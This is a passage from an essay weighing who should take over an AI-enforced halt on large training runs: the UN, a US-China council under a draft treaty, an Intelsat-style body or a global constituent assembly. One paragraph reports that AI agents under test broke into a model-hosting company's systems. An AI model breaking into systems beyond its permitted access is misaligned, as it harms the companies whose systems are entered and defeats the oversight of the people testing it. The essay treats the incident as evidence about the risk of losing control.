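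Critics mainly objected that the UN governed without the Timorese. Jarat Chopra, who ran its office for district administration until he resigned in 2000, compared the UN's legal position to that of a pre-constitutional monarch. The head of the mission, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, then formed a cabinet in which Timorese held half the posts. The institutions he left behind were weak. In 2006 the army and police split and fought each other, about 150,000 people fled their homes, and foreign troops returned.

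Kosovo was a province of Serbia until NATO's bombing drove out Serbian forces in June 1999. In Resolution 1244 the UN Security Council put it under a UN mission, whose first regulation gave the head of the mission all legislative and executive authority and control of the courts. Other organisations did much of the work. The European Union ran reconstruction, and NATO supplied a separate force of about 50,000 soldiers at the start. The mission built a police service and held elections for an assembly in 2001. In March 2004 it failed to stop riots that killed 19 people and drove some 4,000 from their homes, most of them Serbs.

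Kosovo also shows how hard it is to hold the UN to account. The mission housed displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families in camps on land contaminated with lead, and many of their children fell ill. In 2016 the mission's own human rights panel found that the mission had violated the families' rights, and recommended compensation. Instead of paying it, the UN set up a voluntary fund for community projects. The UN has immunity in national courts, so the families had no other way to seek compensation. The hospital that loses its servers in the running case would be in a similar position, unless the UN waived its immunity for such claims in advance.

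The UN missions in East Timor and Kosovo had different outcomes because of a clause in their mandates. East Timor's mandate had an expiry date, which the Security Council extended until independence. Kosovo's continues until the Council decides otherwise. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but Russia does not recognise it and can veto any decision to close the mission, so a small UN staff is still there. An open-ended mandate like Kosovo's suits a halt on AI but not a temporary government. Whoever held power after a broad halt would therefore need an open-ended mandate for the halt and one with an expiry date for governing territory.

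The UN can also end its rule on time but transfer power badly. It governed western New Guinea for seven months in 1962 and 1963 and then handed it to Indonesia, which later confirmed its rule through a unanimous vote of about a thousand hand-picked delegates.

These cases suggest only that the UN can take over at short notice, organise elections and leave. Each territory had at most about two million people, and the UN did work that governments have done for centuries. Member states supplied the armed force. For AI, the UN would have to borrow engineers, many of them from the countries it was supposed to be checking.

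### South Africa and South West Africa

The trusteeship system depended on the consent of whoever held the territory. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1946 South Africa asked the General Assembly to let it annex the territory. The Assembly refused and invited it to sign a trusteeship agreement instead. The other powers with remaining mandates were signing such agreements or about to, but South Africa declined. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the Charter did not oblige South Africa to sign, but that it was still bound by the mandate and could not change the territory's status alone.

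The Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and the Court found South Africa's presence illegal in 1971, but South Africa stayed. Western permanent members vetoed mandatory sanctions over Namibia several times, as late as April 1987, and Namibia became independent in 1990. The UN was legally right for decades but could do little to enforce its position. A holder acting in good faith would sign whatever the UN needed, so the danger after a halt is that a state refuses to let the UN run the sensors on its territory. The enforcing system reduces that state's leverage because the sensors are already there and working. If they broke and the state kept the repair crews out, the UN would again need the consent of a state that refused to give it, as it did in 1946.

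### What the UN has on AI

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), but neither body can give orders.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to two. The United States was one of the two votes against. The panel's annual reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they exclude military uses of AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises a dilemma described in the panel's preliminary report of July 2026. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear,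 it may be too late to act. Anyone deciding whether to lift a halt would face the same dilemma, because the clearest proof that a training run is dangerous is the damage it does.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's job. Coming from the UN's own scientists, this suggestion could help the Council declare a threat to peace. The Council has begun to take an interest, and Hindustan Times'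 *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief it that same week.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) found that participants' statements offered very little on a forum to keep AI development from endangering peace, and that the most promising common ground was universal access to AI. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reported that one of the co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, acknowledged the risks but said that governments should not "stop the innovation". A body with that outlook would be poorly suited to overseeing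 a halt.

On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, also pointed to a call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. These tasks come close to two of the holder's five functions. At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. However, the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*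 reports that the framework is meant to help each country develop its own ways of managing the risks.

### Enforcement power, speed and skill

The most serious recent criticism comes from the London think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the UN generally can't override sovereign states on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up, which spending cuts are making worse. They add that its habit of deciding by consensus tends to weaken agreements. They were writing about a world in which the United States and China are racing, and a halt would change how each of these points applies.

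The UN's lack of enforcement power is its least important weakness here, because the holder would be handing over a system that can enforce rules without anyone's cooperation. The UN has never had such a system. It would also be the UN's only real means of enforcement, so the UN could not replace the system if a great power disabled it.

The Council's slowness is partly an advantage, because nobody should lift a halt quickly and the system itself handles anything that has to happen within minutes. But slow decisions would do real harm if the system shut down a hospital by mistake, or if somebody found a way to train dangerous models below the limit. The Council would have to delegate such cases to a small group that is always on duty, can act overnight and must report afterwards.

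The shortage of technical skill is the strongest of the three objections, and a halt makes it worse. A UN that struggles to follow today's AI would have to supervise a more capable system, and without its own experts it would rely on the system's reports about itself. Guterres seems to share this worry. He said at the Barbados summit that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power to a few companies and individuals, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

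Jerome Glenn, who chairs a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a council of former General Assembly presidents, has a plan that would build some of this skill (Glenn, 2026). He wrote it in January, before the Chatham House paper. He wants a UN observatory to track progress towards AGI, a system for certifying that AI systems are safe, a framework convention with tiers of risk and red lines, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. He acknowledges that the agency's job would be hard, since AGI, unlike uranium, could rewrite its own code. An observatory that had been running for some years before a halt would give the UN people who could question the enforcing system's reports. If the halt came first, Glenn's plan would help much less.

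He has less evidence that this could work. He argues that shared fear of nuclear war led to agreements that controlled the arms race, and that fear of AGI could do the same. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the treaties limiting their own arsenals directly with each other. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), a friendly review by someone who conducted some of the interviews, reports that Glenn's 2025 book on the subject draws on 55 experts and an online panel of 229 people. The reviewer says the book contains many contradictory suggestions. The book is useful as a collection of ideas, but a survey can't show that a UN agency would be competent.

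The Chatham House paper contains a better argument for the UN. Wilkinson and colleagues compared past crises and concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions. After the Chernobyl disaster, the International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate rules on nuclear safety. After the 2008 financial crisis, rich countries made most of the new rules, and poorer countries had to accept them. An AI-enforced halt would be a larger shock than either, and a UN handover would at least give every member a seat from the start. The paper also recommends drafting agreements in advance, as the United States did with an amendment on refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. A resolution transferring the halt to the Security Council could be drafted in advance too.

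The functions would not all have to move at once. The Council could immediately take over the decision on whether to lift the halt, because it needs no engineers to leave a halt in place. The holder could keep detecting breaches until UN inspectors passed the same planted-breach test as national inspectors, which could take many years on present budgets.

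## The case for a new multinational body

The UN already has members and legal powers, but its vetoes, pay scales and procedures were not designed for overseeing a halt on AI development. Governments founding a new body could design these for the task. They could also limit the body to that task, which would be hard to do with the UN because it already has authority over war and sanctions.

The Security Council's five vetoes reflect who won the Second World War. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands, materials from Japan and factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and none of the four has a veto. A new body could give countries votes according to how much they could do to keep or break the halt. A country able to break it would then have a way to object without leaving.

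A new body could also set its own salaries and recruit people who know how to build advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. A halt would put many of them out of work, and they are the people most able to help someone break it. Governments faced a similar problem after the Cold War, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. AI researchers may also be the keenest to see the halt end, since it forbids the work they trained for. The new body should therefore employ them on detection and give them no vote on lifting the halt.

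The best argument for giving the new body a single task is that the holder could then destroy the wider power instead of handing it over. The Security Council could find a lawful use for a switch that blacks out a region, but a body whose treaty covers only large training runs could not, so destroying the switch would not deprive it of anything it needs.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a full treaty for such a body, with fifteen articles and a commentary. They wrote it for a halt that governments agree on and enforce themselves, so the treaty has no holder and no enforcing system. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. The Council can act only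 by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries can sign the treaty, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote unless the Council adds them as members.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as in the running case. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Below 10^22, anyone may train freely. The draft caps further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They think a treaty can't stop people from using these models, since developers have published many of them, but can stop people from improving them much.

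The draft treaty also covers much smaller sites than the holder monitors in the running case. Any group of more than 16 high-end chips must be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. But 25 hidden groups of that size, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need only about a month, so the lower threshold narrows the gap that the twenty small sites exploited but doesn't close it.

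Suppose the holder in the running case hands the enforcing system to the technical body and the decision to lift the halt to the Council, and ten years later the same proposal to allow runs of 10^25 operations comes up. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend any part of the treaty by consensus, so Washington and Beijing could agree to allow such runs, and either could refuse. The other governments, which represent about four-fifths of the world's people, could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions require substantial support from the parties, but their text requires only the Council's support.

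The treaty has no end date, so the halt continues by default, as it should. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment research field with a long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The articles on amendment and duration don't mention these conditions, so the Council would not have to check whether they had been met.

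The halt could also end without an amendment. The technical body can change the training limit unless a Council member vetoes it. It can also authorise runs above the limit for purposes the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. In both cases, the two governments could let the limit rise by doing nothing, which would amount to lifting the halt. A recipient that adopted this draft should therefore require a positive vote instead.

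Tightening the limit is harder. The Director-General can lower it at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both members of the Council approve it. A government whose companies profit from models just under the limit could therefore block a reduction, as a permanent member could in the Security Council. The draft tries to make reductions less necessary by banning research into better training methods as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Enforcing this ban would mean interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and putting auditors in some organisations.

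The vetoes could obstruct an AI system that enforces the halt. If the technical body decided whether to stop a training run, the United States could veto stopping an American one. Inspections of suspicious sites also need consensus, so either member could refuse an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers to watch each other through their intelligence services. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may act alone, if necessary by cyberattack or airstrike, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. In the running case, the holder could avoid much of this by writing the order to stop forbidden runs into the treaty, so that stopping one requires no decision that a government can veto.

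Remedies for mistakes would be weaker than under national government. Only governments can use the draft's dispute procedure, so the hospital that loses its servers would have to persuade its own government to complain. If the complaint was not settled, it would go to the Council.

Any party may leave the treaty with twelve months' notice. During that time it must let the others remove or disable its large groups of chips and its machines for making advanced chips, and Article XII still applies to it afterwards. These terms are meant to lengthen its breakout time, the time a party that breaks the halt needs to build a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues admit such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. If China or the United States left, the other would be the only remaining member of the original Council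 and would have to disarm a great power. An enforcing system that kept working would make disarming it much easier, because the system could shut down the departing country's computing sites during the notice period.

### How Intelsat worked

Another option is a body in which many countries vote but some votes count for more. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes Intelsat as a precedent. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone. COMSAT, a company it had set up to do so, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. But the US government wanted to win over developing countries during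 the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that effort.

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted too. Newcomers could never get more than 17% in total, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

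The United States got these terms quickly because it promised to renegotiate them. It called a conference in February 1969, Japan and Australia later proposed a compromise, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, so the dominant country gave up its majority on schedule. They also took management away from COMSAT, over a transition that lasted until 1979. This promise worked better than Britain's promise to return the Chagos Islands because the original agreements required the United States to call the talks, whereas Britain's duty depended on whether the base was still needed.

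In 2001 Intelsat's members turned it into a private company. Regional satellites and undersea cables had taken much of its business, and competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination required the same cuts for poor countries, and with the Cold War over, the United States had much less reason to pay for their goodwill. A halt could lose its supporters in a similar way if it succeeded for so long that ministers forgot the danger it was meant to prevent. Selling the system that enforces the halt could be disastrous, whereas selling satellites did little harm, so the founding treaty should forbid a sale and say who takes over the system if the body dissolves.

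### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Forethought assumes that the United States would reject China as a founder, but China could join later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

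Voting power depends on share ownership. The United States gets 52% of the shares, the other eight founders get 15% between them, and all countries in good standing divide 10%, half of it equally and half by population. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies can't vote. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1% unless it bought more.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or amending the treaty, need two-thirds. The nine founders together have 67%, just enough to make these decisions without anyone else. The United States might not even need the other founders. Until somebody buys the last 23%, or if companies buy all of it, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, slightly more than two-thirds. The main proposal prevents this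 by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule, and anyone who adopted the plan would need to restore it.

This body would be a strange choice to receive power after a halt, because its purpose is to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. The draft treaty requires members to seek approval only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the running case. Giving the body this power would therefore end the full halt, since members would do the work the halt had forbidden while outsiders still faced restrictions. Forethought argues that a developer far ahead of its rivals could slow down at dangerous moments. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly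 from racing might accept this transfer as a good way to end a halt, but someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument would see it as the disaster the halt was meant to prevent.

In the running case, the United States could probably restart training on its own, because the draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a training run or changing the threshold. The project must follow a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes, but the other members' clearest chance to object comes when they vote on deploying a finished model, which is too late if the training itself creates the danger.

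The other founders would still have some physical control. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If each of them could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop a training run that it lacked the votes to block. The project would also encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders if this proves technically possible, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Countries outside the project would get cheap access to its models and a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty, as long as they didn't train large models themselves, but they would have almost no say in whether the halt ended.

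The plan's interim period would work better for a halt than for building AGI. Forethought wants a permanent treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's smaller members were bargaining in 1969 with a country that had better satellites, but five years after AGI, the new body's smaller members might be bargaining with one that had superintelligence and no longer needed them. During a halt, nobody gains such a lead, so a promise to renegotiate is worth more. The interim terms would have to stay in force until new ones replaced them, or a failed conference could end the halt.

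A body whose only task is to maintain the halt could still copy the weighted votes, the interim term and the shared switches. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious AI project under global monitoring as one condition for lifting the halt. Something like Intelsat for AGI could later become that project, though it would need China's consent to count as global.

### A new body formed around China

Governments have already founded one new body for AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The organisation is based there, follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is supposed to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its main functions include harmonising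 technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from RCC, a regional communications body with six members among the founders. These functions don't include limiting training runs, and supporting open-source AI could even work against a halt, since nobody can recall a model after people have copied it.

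The membership suggests that new bodies may form by bloc. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, which make up 28 of the 29 founders. Apart from Cuba, then, at most one founder came from North America or western Europe. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed two weeks later.

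This evidence has limits. China had invited everyone to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Guterres attended the signing. Brazil and Indonesia, which both signed, also have close ties with the United States. Joining a standards body commits a government to little, so membership doesn't show whom these governments would trust with a switch that controls their computing sites. Still, the founders of Intelsat for AGI would be almost entirely American allies, and the two bodies could plausibly exist side by side.

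In 1971 the Soviet Union launched Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat that stayed small and did it little harm. Two satellite networks can operate at once, but a halt can't last under two bodies with different limits, because developers would move to wherever the limit was higher. This is the strongest reason to prefer a council that includes both the United States and China, even though it leaves out almost every other country.

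### Would two states rule the rest?

The obvious objection to such a council is that two governments would make rules for nearly two hundred countries. Scher and colleagues reply that no halt can work unless both the United States and China take part, and that a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties have to agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. By these estimates, a halt needs both countries but can't rely on them alone, so the treaty has to give other countries a reason to cooperate.

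An AI-enforced halt weakens the reply. Before a halt, the United States and China can demand special treatment because either could wreck the agreement by building superintelligence. In the running case, the enforcing system stops their training runs as easily as anyone else's, so they have less to bargain with. They would recover that advantage if the system broke down, because they have many of the chips and engineers. That possibility is a good reason to give each of them a veto over lifting the halt, but it doesn't justify letting the two of them lift it without anyone else's agreement.

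A better rule would lift the halt only if the United States, China and two-thirds of all the parties voted to do so. Scher and colleagues could accept this without giving up much, since they want the halt to be hard to end, and the technical body could still tighten the limit quickly. The rule would also help protect one of the draft's best features, that the same limit applies to the United States and China as to everyone else. West Germany had no such assurance, because the countries that supervised its promise kept their own weapons. As the draft stands, the United States and China could amend the treaty to exempt themselves and leave everyone else bound.

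Article XII is harder to defend. It lets parties use force against states that never signed, and the draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one. The enforcing system might make airstrikes unnecessary, but a foreign body would still be stopping computation on the territory of countries outside the treaty without their consent.

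Scher and colleagues also accept that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might otherwise end up under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This is a good argument for a halt over a race, but a weaker one for this particular body, because in the running case the halt already exists and the alternative is a different recipient.

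Two members may also deadlock. Appointing the Director-General and adopting the budget need consensus, so either government could leave the technical body without a head or money. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The treaty could guard against this by keeping the previous budget and Director-General in place until the Council agreed on new ones.

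### Starting without a record

Even a well-designed new body would have no track record to judge it by. The UN has shown that it can take on a new task at short notice and survive running parts of it badly. But only the holder has experience of running an AI-enforced halt, so the UN's advantage is smaller than it looks.

Intelsat also began without a record, and it covered every inhabited continent within five years, partly because COMSAT managed the system while the member countries made the decisions. The holder could play a similar part, operating the enforcing system for a fixed period under a council that it didn't control. One danger is that the holder would understand the system far better than the council supervising it. COMSAT gave up management only under the permanent agreements, which took effect four years after talks on them began, and the transition took another six. A holder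 that wants to leave should agree on the date in the first treaty.

Governments could also build a track record before they need one. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical staged approach that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China and limited disclosures about chips. The two would then share confidential information about their most dangerous systems, warn each other of large training runs, and test ways of checking compliance before accepting any limits. Inspectors who had worked together through these stages would have some idea of each other's competence and honesty by the time they took charge of a halt.

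If the halt comes first, the new body will have to learn its work while doing it, and the treaty creating it will take time to negotiate. Intelsat's interim agreements took about two years, even though the governments were friendly and the subject was telephone calls. A treaty on AI would have to include rivals and settle far more. Until the new body was ready, the holder would have to either keep its power or let the Security Council decide whether to lift the halt.

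## The case for a global constituent assembly

Governments would write the treaty behind any new multinational body and decide who got the votes. Most people would have a say only through their government, which many of them never chose. A global constituent assembly would instead have a mandate from the world's people to decide who controls advanced AI and under what rules, and would then dissolve. Unlike the UN or a new agency, it would choose the long-term recipients of the holder's power without becoming one itself.

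### From Sieyès to superintelligence

The case for an assembly rests on constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, as distinct from the powers a constitution grants. The French priest Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the idea its classic form in his pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789). The king was nearly bankrupt and had summoned the Estates-General, an assembly in which the clergy, the nobility and everyone else traditionally had one vote each. The clergy and nobility could therefore outvote well over nine-tenths of the population. Sieyès argued that no existing body could settle whether to keep this arrangement, because a body that gets its powers from a constitution has no authority to rewrite it. Only the nation could do that, through representatives with a special mandate. In June 1789, on his proposal, the commoners' deputies declared themselves the National Assembly,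 and they went on to write a constitution.

In the 1920s the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, took the idea further. He thought a constitution is a people's decision about their political form, and that no earlier law limits them in making that decision.

Supporters of a global assembly argue that whoever decides whether and how people build superintelligence after a halt has power over humanity's whole future. Governments and the UN got their authority for other purposes, and none of their mandates covers that much power. Supporters conclude that only a body humanity calls for this purpose may settle who gets it.

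The claim about existing mandates has some academic support. Corradetti and Sartor (2016), introducing a set of papers on global constitutionalism, report that the contributors share the belief that international law loses constitutional legitimacy when its makers lose touch with constituent will. They add that many other scholars see only a sensible division of labour between national and international law. Those scholars have a point, since voters don't give a parliament a list of permitted subjects, and the Security Council has already stretched "threat to the peace" to cover an epidemic. Some famous constitutions were also written by people who exceeded their mandates. The French deputies of 1789 had come to discuss the king's debts, and Congress had asked the American convention of 1787 only to revise the Articles of Confederation. A new mandate would be better than an old one, but that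 doesn't make an old one worthless.

How much power a body has over the whole future depends on which part of the halt it controls. A body that keeps the limit at 10^24 operations postpones the big decisions, though some medicines and wealth are lost. A body that lifts the halt may make a decision that nobody can reverse. A Forethought note on governing a period of very fast AI-driven progress lists other questions that would soon follow, including who owns resources in space, what rights digital beings have, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. No existing institution has a mandate to decide all of these. The case for a global assembly is therefore strong when the task is deciding whether to lift the halt and weak when the task is detecting breaches.

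The last step assumes that "humanity" can call an assembly, but there may be no global people to do so. An essay published by Reset DOC, a forum for debate between cultures, describes the idea that a political community has a constitution only if its people enact the founding documents, whereas governments enact treaties. The legal scholar Dieter Grimm used this idea to deny that the European Union's treaties are a constitution, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas used it to argue that they are. The essay describes both uses as implausible. Because this test has given opposite results for the same institution, it is a poor guide to whether humanity could enact a constitution.

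Supporters can also reply that making a constitution helps create a people. When Indians began drafting theirs in 1946, they spoke hundreds of languages and had never governed themselves as one democracy, yet their constitution has been in force since 1950. But Indians already had a common administration and a long campaign against a common ruler. Humanity has neither, and although several groups have drafted world constitutions, no state has given up power to one. The practical side of this objection matters more than the philosophical side. People accept being outvoted by their compatriots partly because they expect to win other votes later. It is much less clear that Americans would accept being outvoted by India and China on a subject where they think a mistake could kill them.

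### Choosing the members

Leaving aside who may call the assembly, its members could come from elections, from governments or from a lottery.

Elections would give the clearest mandate, but somebody has to allocate the seats. If an assembly of 1,000 allocated them in proportion to population, each seat would represent about 8.2 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people in 2025. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 9,500 people, would need more than 860 times its population to qualify for a seat.

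A degressive rule gives smaller countries more seats per person. A mild version gives each of the UN's 193 members one seat and divides the other 807 by population. India, with 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, then gets about 145 seats. A stronger version allocates seats in proportion to the square root of population, with at least one for each country.

| Country | Population | Equal shares | One seat each, the rest by population | Square root of population |
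|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 178 | 145 | about 45 |
| United States | 347 million | 42 | 35 | about 22 |
| Tuvalu | 9,500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule for allocating seats would determine which countries could block decisions. Under equal shares, India and China would have about 351 seats between them, enough to block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Under the mild rule they would have about 286 and would need allies. The 129 least populous countries have 8% of the world's people but can pass a resolution in the General Assembly. They would have about 80 seats under equal shares and 194 under the mild rule. The square-root rule is meant to protect small countries, but it would make an American's vote count for about twice as much as an Indian's. That would be hard to defend in an assembly whose whole justification is that it speaks for humanity.

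Somebody would also have to run the elections. China's 170 or so members would probably be people the Communist Party had approved, and an assembly that refused to seat them would leave out a sixth of the world's people.

An assembly of national governments' delegates would be quicker to convene. Guerreschi, in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, calls for an intergovernmental constituent assembly modelled on the convention of 1787. He notes that five American states started that process at Annapolis in 1786, which suggests that a few willing governments could start this one. State legislatures chose most of the 1787 delegates, and Arato (2012), in *Conventions, Constituent Assemblies, and Round Tables*, observes that the convention was neither elected nor popular in origin. It could only recommend a text, which then went to elected conventions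 in the states. Governments' delegates could similarly draft a text for national referendums. Without those referendums, an assembly of delegates acting on their governments' instructions would be a treaty conference, and the argument from constituent power would give it no special standing.

In Forethought's note, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month and hold a convention. Other countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to give "input", but the Americans would probably make the final decisions. Forethought considered giving other countries more power and judged it much less feasible politically. In making that judgement, Forethought assumes a race in which the United States has a lead to protect, and in proposing a one-month pause, it assumes that the lead is longer than a month. After an AI-enforced halt nobody has a lead, so there is less reason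 to limit other countries to giving input or to limit the convention to a month.

Choosing members by lottery would avoid campaigns and party lists. A thousand people picked at random from the whole world would include about 178 Indians, give or take 24, while Tuvalu would have roughly one chance in 860 of having a member. No faction could know in advance whom to bribe. But many people would decline, and a government could still threaten the families of those who accepted. In 2021 organisers in several countries used a lottery to gather a global assembly of 100 people on climate change, which issued a non-binding declaration.

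In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a more elaborate plan with three tiers. Chatbots from the big AI companies would consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, would lead to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. There is some evidence that this could work on a large scale. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 of its users in a week.

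Landemore proposes the chatbot stage because she fears time is short. A halt removes that pressure, so an assembly could skip the stage, which is also the least trustworthy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 leading models, which found that many had more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries covered by a large survey. Another danger in the running case is that the most capable AI available to summarise people's views might be the enforcing system, whose future the assembly has to decide.

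She admits that the early drafts would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. This is a good defence of a text that people can amend, but a weaker one of a decision to lift the halt, because there may be no later generation to correct that decision. Her global constitution would also have only moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so a holder who wanted the assembly's decision to take effect would have to promise beforehand to carry it out.

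### Why somebody else must hold the system

However its members are chosen, an assembly of 1,000 can't do the holder's daily work. Twenty hidden sites could finish a forbidden training run in about two days, and the assembly might take longer than that to set its agenda. Telling a forbidden run from a lawful one requires engineers, as well as confidential data that companies and governments would not want a thousand people to see.

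Combining the two jobs is also dangerous, because an assembly that controlled the enforcing system could use it to get its way. Schmitt's theory would give it an excuse. Arato describes how Colombia's president tried to limit what the 1991 constituent assembly could discuss, and the Supreme Court replied that constituent power is bound only by limits it sets for itself. The assembly then moved to dissolve Congress early. In Venezuela in 1999, the Supreme Court denied that the assembly had unlimited power but could not stop it from acting as if it did. An assembly that behaved like this would be far harder to stop if it could switch off the world's computing sites.

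Drafting may also take years, and it may fail. Chile spent over two years protesting, bargaining and arguing about a new constitution, and in September 2022 its voters rejected the draft by a wide margin, as Democracy Paradox's *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making* (2022) recounts. They rejected a second draft in December 2023 and kept the old constitution. Someone therefore has to control the system that enforces the halt throughout, under rules that still work if the assembly produces nothing.

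### South Africa, 1993–1996

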